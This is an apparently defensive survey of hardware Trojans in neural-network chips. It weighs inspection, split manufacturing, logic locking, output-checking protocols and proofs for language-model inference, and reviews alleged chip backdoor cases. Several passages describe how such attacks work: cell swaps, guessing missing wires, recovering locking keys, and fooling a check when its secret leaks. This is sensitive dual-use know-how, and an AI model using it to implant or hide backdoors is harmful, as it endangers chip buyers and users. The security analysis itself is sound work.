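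The researchers made such a swap in the layout of a small processor. Replacing two cells in the 28nm version, or three in the 65nm version, made the processor treat every program as if it had full privileges. They did not have the altered processors manufactured.

An attacker would find it harder to hide an error in a neural network this way. A reversed signal is wrong all the time, so the chip would probably fail an ordinary test unless the signal had little effect on the output for most inputs. The attacker also needs a trigger, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to require many more replaced cells. The designer can also keep the look-alike cells out of the layout.

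*Changes in other layers*

Both studies examined the layer that contains the logic cells but not the wires above it. Their methods would therefore miss the swapped adder wires in Heidary and Joardar's ageing attack and any change to the weights in the upper metal layers of Liu and colleagues' design. To detect these changes, a buyer would have to photograph the wiring layers from the front and compare them with the layout.

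Changes in a transistor's impurities are even harder to see because the shapes stay the same. To detect them, an inspector needs good images of the contact layer. Dubrova and colleagues cite an estimate that these cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. Some microscope techniques make impurities visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that covering a whole chip with them would be expensive and difficult.

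### From 28nm to current AI chips

The smallest process in these experiments, 28nm, is much older than those used for current AI chips, such as 4nm for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and 6nm for Taalas's HC1. The 20nm, 16nm, 10nm, 7nm and 5nm generations came after 28nm, and 4nm is a refinement of 5nm.

Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will look even more alike in newer processes, because a denser layout leaves less room for variation. This is a reasonable guess, but they base it on a single 28nm library and have no measurements from newer processes.

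The size of the chips is a separate problem. The inspected part of the 28nm chip measured 0.96 square millimetres and took 36 hours to photograph. Each chip in Liu and colleagues' proposed language-model system measures 827 square millimetres, about 860 times as much. At the same speed, one microscope would need

860 × 36 hours ≈ 31,000 hours

or about three and a half years. Ten microscopes would need about four months. The rate of false alarms in Dorschel and colleagues' reanalysis would give someone about 78,000 pictures to check. Both figures are probably too low, because a 5nm chip has smaller and more closely packed cells. A government or a large chip company could afford faster equipment, but nobody has shown in these studies that the method works at that scale.

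Inspection is much more practical for cheap devices with small networks. The accelerators in *HAMLOCK* measure about 0.1 to 2.8 square millimetres in a 45nm process. At the speed of the 28nm experiment, a microscope could photograph each one in four hours to four and a half days. Companies that choose older processes to save money on masks can therefore also inspect their chips more easily.

### How many chips to inspect

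The buyer can photograph only a sample of the chips, and Warnecke and colleagues object that the effort doesn't scale to large numbers.

The objection is weaker if the foundry has changed the masks for the whole order, because every chip then has the same alteration. Imaging one chip is sufficient, provided that the images cover the right layers and are good enough to show the change.

If the foundry has altered only some of the chips, the buyer has to pick one of them by chance. With a share p of altered chips in a large order, the number the buyer must inspect for a 95% chance of including at least one is

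n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this gives 2.996 / 0.01005 ≈ 298.1, so the buyer needs 299 chips.

| Share of altered chips | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Photographing 299 chips at 36 hours each would keep one microscope busy for about 15 months. A sample of 299 is enough only if the inspector always recognises an altered chip. If the inspector misses the change half the time, the buyer needs to photograph 598 chips.

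The buyer should test one chip from each of many wafers across the order. A foundry that uses a second mask will probably alter whole wafers, so the buyer would learn little about the rest of the order from 299 chips cut from three wafers. If the attacker is targeting one particular customer, the sample has to come from that customer's delivery.

If the foundry alters only a few chips, the buyer has clean ones to compare them with. The buyer can measure the power and timing of every chip in the delivery without damaging any, then photograph only those that behave differently under a microscope. This reduces the number of chips to photograph only if the Trojan is large enough to stand out from the normal variation between chips.

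## Can the design itself guard against an untrusted manufacturer?

A designer who does not trust the foundry can try to keep it from learning what the circuit does or from finding room to change it. The designer can also have a trusted device check the finished chip's calculations, to catch wrong answers as they occur.

Hiding the circuit makes a planned error harder to prepare, but researchers have defeated many published methods of hiding it. Checking works even if the trigger is extremely rare, provided the designer can get the checking device from someone they trust.

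### Splitting manufacture between two foundries

In split manufacturing, an untrusted advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wires. A trusted foundry, which can be less advanced, adds the remaining wires on top. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) describes the first foundry's view as a "sea of largely unconnected gates". The second foundry sees wiring without any gates.

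Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford suggested split manufacturing to the US defence research agency DARPA in about 2006, and IARPA later ran a programme on it. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) reports that test chips made this way had almost no faults and lost about 5% in performance.

The two manufacturing processes have to fit together. Where they meet, a vertical connection from the second foundry must land on a wire from the first, with a margin on each side:

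minimum wire width ≥ connection width + 2 × margin

For example, if the connection is 100 nanometres wide and needs a margin of 20 nanometres on each side, the wire below it must be at least 140 nanometres wide. Modern processes add more complicated rules. Perez and Pagliarini also note that split manufacturing is not part of the normal supply chain, and that two compatible foundries willing to work together are hard to find.

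The first foundry may be able to guess the missing wires, because layout software puts connected gates close together to keep the wires short. If an unconnected output is 1 micrometre from one unconnected input and 50 from another, the nearer input is the better guess. Researchers call this a proximity attack.

Splitting the chip at a lower layer leaves more wires unconnected, which makes the missing connections harder to guess. But memory blocks typically use four or five wiring layers, so the designer would have to redesign any block that the split cuts through.

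*Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017) reports that an advanced version of the proximity attack defeated most protections proposed until then, but Perez and Pagliarini found that some studies claimed almost perfect reconstruction and others only slight success. They agree that the protection disappears if someone inside the design house gives the foundry the full netlist.

Clements and Lao doubt that hiding the circuit would help much with a neural network, because its operations are so modular that split manufacturing and similar methods could create very little ambiguity. They did not test this, but the objection is reasonable for the architecture. An engineer who sees thousands of identical groups of adders can recognise a layer of neurons even if some wires are missing.

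The objection is weaker for the weights, because repetition shows where the neurons are but not which numbers the network learned. The attack by Clements and Lao depends on those numbers, so a designer may gain more by hiding the weights than the structure around them.

### Could a second foundry add the weights?

In the language-model chips proposed by Liu and colleagues, the weights are in four of the upper wiring layers. A foundry can print these layers with deep-ultraviolet light, which is older and cheaper technology than the extreme-ultraviolet light needed for the finest layers below. In principle, a trusted foundry could make the weight layers and everything above them, so the advanced foundry would never receive the weights. This is an inference from combining the design with split manufacturing, and how much the arrangement would cost is an open question.

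The proximity attack would have little information to use. The layers below are the same whatever the weights, so the position of the gates doesn't indicate which of the 16 regions an input wire will end in.

The trusted foundry would need deep-ultraviolet machines and would have to align its wires precisely with those of a 5nm process. Any mistake would ruin wafers for which the designer had already paid most of the manufacturing cost. The foundry would also receive the weights, so the designer would have to trust it with the model.

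This arrangement would give a public model very little protection. The advanced foundry could probably recognise gpt-oss 120B from its dimensions, such as the 2,880 inputs of a typical neuron, and download the weights. If the model were private, the arrangement would prevent the foundry from calculating a trigger and a matching change to the activations, but the foundry could still add a fault that doesn't require knowing the weights, such as a counter that spoils every fifth answer.

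Loading the weights into memory after manufacture keeps them from both foundries and needs no unusual production steps. But the designer loses much of the energy saving from hard-wiring, and the chip is still vulnerable to a programmable Trojan like the one Warnecke and colleagues designed.

### Locking the logic

Logic locking, which makes a circuit depend on a secret key that the foundry does not receive, can also hide what individual gates do.

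**Example – a locked gate**

A designer needs an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. They feed its output and one bit of the key into an XOR gate.

| Inputs | Output with key bit 0 | Output with key bit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit works as the AND gate the designer needs when the key bit is 0, but as a NAND gate, which inverts the output, when the key bit is 1. A designer who needed a NAND gate could have used the same circuit, so the layout does not show which function is correct.

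An attacker with a working chip can find this key bit with a single test. If the inputs are 1 and 1 and the output is 1, the key bit must be 0. For a lock with hundreds of bits, the attacker can use software called a SAT solver to find the most useful inputs for ruling out wrong keys.

A lock slows this search if each wrong key changes the output for only a few inputs, but Xu and colleagues turned this kind of lock into a backdoor.

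Some attacks need only the layout. A program called MuxLink learns how gates are usually connected in the unlocked parts of a circuit, then predicts the connections behind the lock. In *TroLLoc*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested MuxLink on D-MUX, an existing locking scheme. Between 69% and 98% of the key bits MuxLink predicted were correct, depending on the circuit.

Locking is also a poor way to hide hard-wired weights, because there are so many of them. Hiding the sign of each weight in Llama 3.1 8B with one key bit would take a key of 8 billion bits, or 1 gigabyte. The chip would have to store the key and use it in every calculation, so the designer would be loading part of the model into memory again. A shorter key could control many weights with each bit, but it would leave the attacker fewer possibilities to try.

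### Filling the empty space

A foundry can make room for a Trojan by replacing the filler cells in a finished layout. Wang and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with locked gates and the storage for their keys. The circuit needs these parts to work, so the foundry cannot delete them without first finding the key. Otherwise, it would have to make room by moving other gates.

They tested two versions on 12 small designs in a 45nm process, most of them encryption circuits. They then tried to insert nine Trojans with the software engineers use for late changes to a layout.

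| Result | Version with multiplexers | Version with XOR gates |
|---|---|---|
| Average reduction in empty sites | 90.3% | 89.5% |
| Average increase in power use | 18.5% | 17.7% |
| Trojans that became harder to insert | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Trojans that became impractical to insert | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

"Impractical" means the altered layout broke many manufacturing rules or missed its timing targets by a wide margin. An attacker with more time might be able to repair some of these layouts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prevent insertion altogether, and note that none of the winning teams in a 2023 contest on the same problem did so either.

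The protected layouts still had between 185 and about 9,000 empty sites, and one known Trojan, A2, may need only 20. Scattered sites are harder to use because the attacker has to run longer wires between them, which slows the signals, but a very small Trojan might still fit.

MuxLink did much worse against this lock than against D-MUX. On most of the designs, about half of its predictions were correct, which is no better than chance.

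Wang and colleagues did not consider attacks that require a working chip, because the foundry has none when it first receives the layout. On a repeat order, however, the foundry could buy a chip from the first batch, use it to find the key and then alter the second batch.

The method also assumes that the attacker adds ordinary gates, so it would not stop Heidary and Joardar's ageing attack, which swaps wires and needs no extra space. The method increases power use by about 18%, which would be a serious drawback for a small camera or sensor, whose designer may have chosen a custom chip to save power.

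None of the 12 designs was a neural network. The largest had about 16,500 cells, so the tests do not show whether the layout software could fill a large accelerator as densely.

### Checking a layer without repeating it

Most of a neural network's work is multiplying a table of weights by a list of inputs to get a list of outputs. A trusted device can check the result using Freivalds' algorithm, which takes far less work than calculating it. *Slalom* (2018) applies the algorithm to neural networks, using a protected part of a processor to check the work of untrusted hardware.

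Before the chip goes into use, the owner picks a list of random numbers r and calculates s = r·W from their own copy of the weights. The trusted device stores r and s and keeps them secret. For each new input, it tests whether

r·y = s·x

If y is correct, then y = W·x, and both sides equal r·W·x.

**Example – finding one wrong number**

Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the input is x = (5, 6). The correct outputs are 1·5 + 2·6 = 17 and 3·5 + 4·6 = 39.

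The owner has picked r = (2, 3), so s = (2·1 + 3·3, 2·2 + 3·4) = (11, 16).

| Output of the chip | r·y | s·x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (17, 39) | 34 + 117 = 151 | 55 + 96 = 151 | Pass |
| (17, 40) | 34 + 120 = 154 | 55 + 96 = 151 | Fail |

The saving is small here but grows with the size of the layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the check takes 8,192 multiplications, compared with about 16.8 million for the full calculation. The trusted device also stores only 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million weights.

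This check would catch Clements and Lao's Trojan when the trigger arrives, because the tampered chip's activations would no longer match the weights. It would also catch Warnecke and colleagues' replacement weights, because the owner calculates s from the original weights. The owner doesn't need to know or guess the trigger in either case.

*What the check requires*

The chip must use exact arithmetic. If it rounds intermediate sums, the two sides of the check can differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, and tolerating small differences may let a small malicious change through. Accelerators that multiply 8-bit integers and keep the full sums already meet this condition.

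The trusted device needs access to the inputs and outputs of each layer. The check covers only the weighted sums, so the device has to apply the activation function itself. For ReLU, this takes very little computation.

Moving this data off the chip is feasible for a small network. The digit network in Clements and Lao's study has 80,520 neurons, so at 4 bytes per neuron and 30 images a second, the chip would send out just under 10 megabytes a second. A chip designed to keep all its activations inside would need extra connections to send them out.

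The chip must not have access to r. A chip with access to r = (2, 3) could add 3 to the first output and subtract 2 from the second. The result, (20, 37), is wrong, but it passes because r·y is still 40 + 111 = 151.

In practice, the owner picks the numbers in r from a very large range and does the check modulo a large prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. A wrong output then passes with probability 1/p, which is about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime.

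Reusing r weakens the check. *Slalom* states that running n checks with the same r increases the chance of an undetected error by at most a factor of n. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, also warn that the secret can leak over many queries. The problem is less serious if the owner stops using the chip after the first failed check, because a Trojan then cannot learn from its failures.

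A failed check does not supply the right answer, so a car would need a second way to read the sign or a safe response, such as alerting the driver. The check also does not detect a Trojan that leaks information without changing the outputs.

### A slow chip that checks a fast one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) applies the same division of labour to a whole circuit. An untrusted foundry makes a fast chip, the prover, and a trusted but less advanced foundry makes a slower one, the verifier. A trusted company then combines them in one device. The verifier could also be an old processor made before Trojans became a concern.

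For every input, the prover returns an answer and a proof that it followed the intended calculation. The verifier uses the sum-check protocol to send the prover random challenges about each layer of the circuit, and rejects the answer if the responses are inconsistent.

**Example – checking a sum**

The prover claims to have added up the values of g(a, b) = 2a + b + 3ab for all four combinations in which a and b are 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the correct total is 9.

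1. The verifier asks for the sum over b only, with a left open. The honest reply is h(a) = 7a + 1. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The verifier picks a random value for a, such as 4, and calculates h(4) = 29. The prover now has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 29.
3. The prover replies with g(4, b) = 13b + 8, and the verifier checks that 8 + 21 = 29.
4. The verifier picks a random value for b, such as 5. The reply gives 13·5 + 8 = 73, and the verifier calculates g(4, 5) itself and also gets 73.

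If the prover had claimed a total of 10, it would have needed a different first reply, such as 8a + 1, to match that total. At a = 4, this reply gives 33 instead of 29, so the prover would have to defend another false claim in the next step. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a random value of a from a large range almost always exposes the false total.

The verifier could add up the values for four combinations itself. But n variables have 2^n combinations, and the protocol needs only n rounds of questions, so it saves the verifier a great deal of work on large sums.

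For most systems at the time, producing such proofs took at least 100,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. Wahby and colleagues chose a method that needed less work and relied on the untrusted chip being much more advanced than the trusted one. A circuit's area falls with the square of its feature size and its energy use with the cube, so making the features a tenth of the size cuts the area to a hundredth and the energy to a thousandth. That leaves area and energy for producing the proofs.

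They designed both chips and estimated their costs. The pair did better than the trusted technology alone only when the untrusted process was more than a decade ahead and the calculation consisted of tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. On their two examples, a mathematical transform and an operation used in cryptography, the pair was up to two or three times better.

The checks added very high overhead compared with simply trusting the fast chip. The design also had awkward requirements, such as regularly delivering a hard drive of precomputed data to the verifier. The device's builder would have to isolate the prover from everything except the verifier, possibly with separate power supplies.

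Neural networks suit this method in some ways, since they consist mostly of additions and multiplications. But comparisons make the proofs much larger, and ReLU compares every sum with zero.

Garg, who also worked on *Verifiable ASICs*, adapted the approach to neural networks in *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017). *SafetyNets* avoided the problem with ReLU by using networks whose activation function squares its input. It was designed for checking a cloud server's work, but the verifier does not need to trust the server's hardware, so the same proof would expose a tampered chip.

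The tests used networks with three and four layers on handwritten digits and speech. The client did 8 to 80 times less work than if it had run the network itself, and the proofs added less than 5% to the server's work. For practical network sizes, the chance of accepting a wrong result was below one in a billion. The digit network reached 99.4% accuracy, so the squaring function did little harm there, but a company would have to train its network with that function from the start.

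### What proofs cost for language models

Since 2017, researchers have extended such proofs to the activation functions of ordinary models and to much larger networks. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares Solberg's own system with several earlier ones, including FlashProve, which Anthropic developed. The figures for FlashProve in the table come from Merbaum and colleagues.

| System | Year | Model | Time to produce a proof |
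|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | Up to 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes for one inference |
| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on a CPU |
| FlashProve | 2026 | Llama 4, 400 billion weights | 58.8 seconds for one new token after a 1,024-token prompt |
| *Sable* | 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for a text of 4,096 tokens |

The times are not directly comparable because the systems prove different things. FlashProve normally proves one token at a time and keeps the weights secret. It takes less time per prompt when it handles 24 prompts together. *Sable* proves the whole reply, including the random choice among likely tokens, but its proofs would gradually reveal the weights of a private model.

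A *Sable* proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a text of 4,096 tokens. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes one processor core 19 seconds. This might be acceptable for an occasional legal or medical report but is far too slow for a car.

The model also has to run in exact integer arithmetic, which affects its answers. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

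An owner could save money by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers. This works well against frequent faults, but if a Trojan produces a single wrong answer, proving 1% of the answers gives only a 1% chance of catching it.

*Checking instead of proving*

Merbaum and colleagues avoid most of the overhead by using checks like the one with r and s, which add almost no work for the server. The server sends the results of its matrix multiplications to the user's computer, which checks them and does the rest of the calculation.

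The method needs no long-term secret. It first encodes the results with an error-correcting code, which spreads a single wrong number over many positions. The user's computer then checks a few positions that it picks at random each time.

With Llama 4, a laptop without a separate graphics chip produced 7 to 15 checked tokens a second, and a desktop computer produced 24 to 33. Neither computer could have run the model on its own. The model's ability to predict text changed by at most 0.2%.

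The same arrangement should work with a trusted processor in place of the user's computer and a suspect accelerator in place of the server. For a hard-wired chip, this looks more practical than producing a full proof, because the chip only has to send out results it calculates anyway. A proof would require circuits the chip lacks, or separate GPUs that would use up the energy the chip saves.

### Chips from different makers

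An owner can also run the same network on two chips from different foundries and compare the answers. If one chip classifies a road sign as "stop" and the other as "right of way", a trusted processor can raise an alarm. The owner can't tell from two chips alone which answer is wrong, but with three can use the majority answer.

This method works with any activation function and doesn't require observing what happens inside the chips. It would also expose the split backdoors in *HAMLOCK*, which work only on the tampered chip.

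Wahby and colleagues object that so few foundries can make advanced chips that collusion between two is a real possibility. Buying two brands of accelerator is not enough, since TSMC makes chips for many competing companies. The two chips might also contain the same purchased circuit block, with the same Trojan in it.

The cost depends heavily on whether the weights are hard-wired. An owner who loads the weights after manufacture can buy two existing accelerators, which doubles the cost of hardware and electricity. Hard-wiring the weights adds the cost of a second layout and a second set of masks.

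Two untampered chips can also produce slightly different results because they round their sums differently. An image classifier will usually still give the same answer, unless two classes have almost the same score. In a language model, one different token can change everything that follows, so the owner would have to give both chips the same text before comparing each new token. Exact integer arithmetic would avoid these false alarms.

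Clements and Lao considered a related idea, in which several networks with different architectures do the same task, but rejected it as too expensive to build in hardware.

### Making tampering easier to find

Some design choices make a chip easier to inspect, such as keeping look-alike cells out of the layout. Dorschel and colleagues tested the effect of this on the 28nm chip by telling the design software not to use nine types of cell. The chip's area grew by 0.013%, its power use rose by 0.022%, and its timing worsened by 0.047%.

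A foundry could still put one of the banned cells into the chip, but the design would no longer contain a similar-looking cell for it to replace. Designers who plan to have their chips photographed can guard against swapped cells very cheaply this way.

Dorschel and colleagues also recommend protecting the layout file from unnoticed changes on its way to the foundry, limiting who can open it and recording every change. These measures cost little and address attacks by outsiders and individual employees, but they offer no protection if the foundry's management is behind the attack.

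Clements and Lao suggest making networks more robust through adversarial training, in which developers add slightly altered images with correct labels to the training data. The aim is to force an attacker to use a Trojan large enough to measure. A Trojan that took up the same share of a small accelerator as their later watermark would only have to double in size to exceed 0.1% of the design, the upper end of the published limits for detection by power measurements.

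But adversarial training may not have this effect. It teaches a network to cope with altered images, whereas the Trojan changes numbers in the middle of the network, and Clements and Lao acknowledge that such changes are harder to control. A developer could test this in software by training a network with and without adversarial training and counting how many neurons the attack has to change in each version.

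## Has this happened, and who would do it?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone altering a neural-network chip during manufacture. *HAMLOCK* argues that such an attack is practical but acknowledges a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" for deep-learning accelerators. The hardware precedents it cites, neither of which involves a neural network, are backdoors in military-grade FPGAs and in secure boot modules, which check a device's software as it starts.

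The most plausible attacker is a government that wants a weapon or another valuable system to fail and can wait years for the result. Most other attackers can get what they want more easily, for instance by stealing a password or editing a model file.

Three cases often come up in this debate, but none is a confirmed example of a foundry changing a customer's design.

| Case | Alleged backdoor | Who allegedly added it | Response |
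|---|---|---|---|
| ProASIC3 FPGA, 2012 | A hidden function in the chip | The chip's designer | The company confirmed a factory test function but denied that it bypassed customers' security |
| Supermicro servers, 2018 | Extra chips on circuit boards | Chinese military operatives | The companies denied it, and no such chip had appeared in public by 2021 |
| Nvidia H20, 2025 | Tracking and remote shutdown | Nvidia | Nvidia denied it |

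### A hidden function in a military-grade FPGA

In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) examined the ProASIC3, an FPGA from the American company Actel, by then part of Microsemi. Military and industrial customers used it for its strong security. The chip stores its configuration internally, and according to the company's documents, nobody could read it back because the chip had no function for doing so.

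The researchers tested the chip's JTAG port, a standard connection for testing and programming chips. They sent it undocumented commands and measured the chip's power use to work out what each command did. Some of the commands gave access to the configuration, but only with a secret key. The researchers extracted the key in a day and found that it was the same in all chips from four product families.

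Someone with the key could copy a customer's circuit, change its encryption keys or permanently damage the chip. The function was part of the silicon, so the only way to remove it was to replace the chip with a redesigned one.

Microsemi replied that the function was an internal test facility, that it was disabled in every chip the company shipped, and that once a customer had programmed a chip, only the customer's passcode could open it (Schneier, 2012, *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*). It also said that "no designed feature" let anyone get around the user's security (Evertiq, 2012). The researchers answered that they could extract the passcode too, and that Microsemi did not tell customers about a special fuse they had to set to get the full protection.

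Both sides therefore agreed that the function existed but disagreed about whether to call it a backdoor. Robert Graham of Errata Security considered it a debugging interface, according to TechSpot's *China not responsible for US "military chip" backdoor*. He suggested that Actel might have bought the JTAG circuit as a ready-made block without knowing everything it could do.

Some news reports blamed China. The researchers had added to the confusion with an earlier letter to government officials, which said the chip was manufactured in China and the backdoor was "inserted by the manufacturer". Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that the researchers never accused China, and that Microsemi later confirmed to them that they had found the factory test interface. A foundry is therefore very unlikely to have added it.

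The case does show that outsiders can find an undocumented function without a microscope. But this function responded to commands at a test port, and a Trojan that waits for one particular image would not.

### Extra chips on server boards

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that members of a Chinese military unit had put tiny spy chips on server motherboards sold by the American company Supermicro, adding them during manufacture (HSToday). The alleged buyers of the boards included Apple and Amazon. Unnamed US officials said the chips let spies modify a server's operating system and control it remotely (Fortune 2018).

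Apple (2018) replied that it had never found malicious chips in any server. It guessed that the reporters had confused their story with a 2016 incident in which Apple found an infected driver (software, not hardware) on one Supermicro server. Amazon's cloud division also denied finding any altered hardware (AWS, *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article*). US and British security agencies had "no reason to doubt" the companies, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. Supermicro (2018) had an outside firm test a sample of its boards, including the type shown in the article, and the firm found no malicious hardware.

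These companies had reputations to protect, and testing sample boards could miss a few that someone had altered for a particular customer. But their denials were specific and on the record.

According to DatacenterDynamics, a second Bloomberg report in 2021 alleged that in 2010 the US Defense Department had found thousands of its servers sending data to China because of hidden chips, and that the FBI had begun an investigation in 2012. Supermicro again denied that it had ever found a malicious chip.

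Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, argued in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) that if the chips were real, someone would already have published a photograph of one. The new report changed his mind, and he wrote in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021), "I seem to have been wrong."

Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, was less convinced. He noted that Bloomberg relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources, and that a named source had disowned the first report. He also asked why no spy chip had turned up in public.

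The evidence is too weak to confirm Bloomberg's report. Even if the report was right, the operatives added parts to a circuit board and did not change the layout of a customer's chip.

### China's questions about the H20

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 and demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exporting AI chips to China (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The US government had allowed sales of the chip to resume about two weeks earlier.

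The regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. It also mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, according to the translation by TRT World (2025). The Chip Security Act, a bill two members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require mechanisms to detect smuggling. The bill had made no progress when China summoned Nvidia, and it is not evidence about chips already on sale because it was a proposal for future ones.

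Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says building them in would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

The accusation was against the chip's designer, perhaps acting for its government, so it isn't evidence of whether a foundry would tamper with a customer's chip. The Nvidia controversy in PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip* (2026) is about advanced chips reaching China, not tampering.

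### Why the lack of known cases is weak evidence

Schneier's point about the missing photograph is somewhat persuasive for circuit boards, because many people handle them and anyone with a camera can photograph an extra part. But extra gates inside a chip are much harder to see, and inspectors can photograph only a small sample of chips.

A Trojan may also go unnoticed after it has caused harm. *HAMLOCK* points out that the failure could look like a random hardware glitch. Neural networks also make mistakes without any tampering, so engineers investigating why a car misread a stop sign would probably blame the model first. They could run the same image on a trusted computer and compare the answers, but only if the car had saved that exact image. An army that did find a Trojan might keep the discovery secret.

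A short calculation shows how much the chance of discovery matters. Let P be the probability that someone has tampered with such a chip, estimated before considering the lack of reports. Let d be the chance that the public would have heard about it. If there are no reports, the probability becomes

P(1 − d) / (P(1 − d) + 1 − P)

Suppose P is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Chance that the public would have heard | Probability of tampering, given no reports |
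|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 9.9% |

If almost nobody inspects chips, the lack of reports should barely lower our estimate of how likely tampering is, and it gives no reason to raise it. Chips with hard-wired language models are also new and rare, so attackers have had few opportunities to tamper with them.

### The case that the threat is realistic

Warnecke and colleagues write that "a single rogue entity often suffices" to insert a hardware Trojan, though by "entity" they can mean a whole company. Schneier argues that people from dozens of countries work on any modern device, and that any of them could sabotage it if their government told them to. A government could give orders to a foundry's managers, or pressure one employee without the managers knowing.

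The employee would not need to understand neural networks. An intelligence agency could design the change from a copy of the layout, and the employee would only have to replace the original file with the altered one.

Dorschel and colleagues point out that a Trojan may keep working for the device's whole life. An owner who discovers one has to replace every affected chip, at a cost Skorobogatov and Woods call "enormous".

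Deniability makes the attack more attractive to a government. *HAMLOCK* describes a Trojan that stays dormant for months in a military system and then causes what looks like an ordinary fault. The victim may not realise it was attacked and would struggle to prove who was responsible.

Warnecke and colleagues say the growing use of neural networks in military and aerospace systems is a reason to take the threat seriously. In a comment below his 2021 article, Schneier wrote that he knew, independently of Bloomberg's reporting, that the US Defense Department considered the threat real and was funding research into defences. The funding shows that officials are worried, but not that they have found a tampered chip.

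### The case that it is unlikely

Foundries depend on their customers' trust, so a proven case of tampering could drive customers away. Most published versions of this argument are about chip designers. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, said that a proven backdoor would badly damage Nvidia, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025). Nvidia warns that backdoors would "fracture trust in U.S. technology".

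Even an unproven allegation may hurt a company's business. DatacenterDynamics reported in 2021 that some customers appeared to have moved away from Supermicro, although they may have had other reasons.

The risk of losing customers' trust deters a foundry's managers most. It does little to deter an intruder or a bribed employee, and in a war a government might accept the damage to the company. Customers who cannot find another supplier of advanced chips may also have to keep buying from the foundry for a while.

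*Delay and uncertainty*

Months can pass between tampering with a chip and its first use, and the attacker has little control over what happens in between.

**Example – four uncertain steps**

An attacker who alters a chip for a security camera succeeds only if the chip passes its tests, reaches the intended building and still runs the expected network. The attacker must then be able to show the camera the trigger.

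If each of these has a 70% chance and they are independent, the attack as a whole has a

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24%

chance of success. An attacker with a stolen password can find out the same day whether it works.

An attacker who tampers with a hard-wired chip can be fairly sure which network it will run, but may not know where it will be used. A delay between tampering with the chip and exploiting it matters less to a government preparing for a possible war in ten years than to a criminal who wants money now.

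*Cheaper methods*

Schneier also argued in 2018 that there are "easier, more effective, and less obvious ways" to put backdoors in networking equipment. In 2021 he was still concerned about supply chains in general, and he did not withdraw this argument. It also applies to neural networks, since an attacker with an administrator's password may be able to replace the model or change its output. *HAMLOCK* itself describes planting a backdoor in a model's weights as "exceptionally easy".

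The programmable Trojan designed by Warnecke and colleagues faces the same objection, because someone with the access needed to arm it could often change the model file instead. The Trojan is worth the extra trouble mainly when the owner checks the file carefully, so better software security could make hardware attacks more attractive.

Someone who wants money also has little reason to tamper with a chip that has hard-wired weights, since selling a copy of the layout pays sooner and leaves no evidence in the customer's chips.

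*Technical difficulty*

In 2012 Graham thought it "highly improbable" that a manufacturer had added the ProASIC3's hidden function, because adding something so complex to a finished design would be too hard. He thought small changes, such as switching a disabled function back on, would be much easier.

Later work has weakened this objection for small Trojans. Perez and Pagliarini needed only about an hour to add theirs to a finished layout, and the circuits in *HAMLOCK* check just a few bits. Neither result shows that a foundry could easily add a large, complex function. Graham and Schneier were also writing about other kinds of hardware, so neither considered a foundry that already has the network's weights.

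### Three possible targets

The risk depends on what the attacker knows when the chip is made, what the attacker gains from an error, and how quickly the owner can replace the chip. The ratings below are judgements, since nobody has measured these risks.

| Target | Attacker's knowledge during manufacture | Payoff | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge device with hard-wired weights, such as a camera | High: the circuit and the weights | Usually low for one device, higher for a large fleet | Easy for one cheap device, expensive for a fleet |
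| General-purpose GPU in a data centre | Low: the circuit, but usually not the model | High for spying or disruption, low for a planned error | Easy for one GPU, very expensive for all of them |
| Weapon or medical device | High if the weights are hard-wired, otherwise limited | Very high for some weapons, usually lower for medical devices | Slow |

*A hard-wired edge device*

Preparing a precise error to fool one camera is rarely worth the work, since a burglar can cover the lens instead. An attacker gains more if a million cars contain the same chip, and the manufacturer would then have to recall the cars to remove the Trojan.

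*A data-centre GPU*

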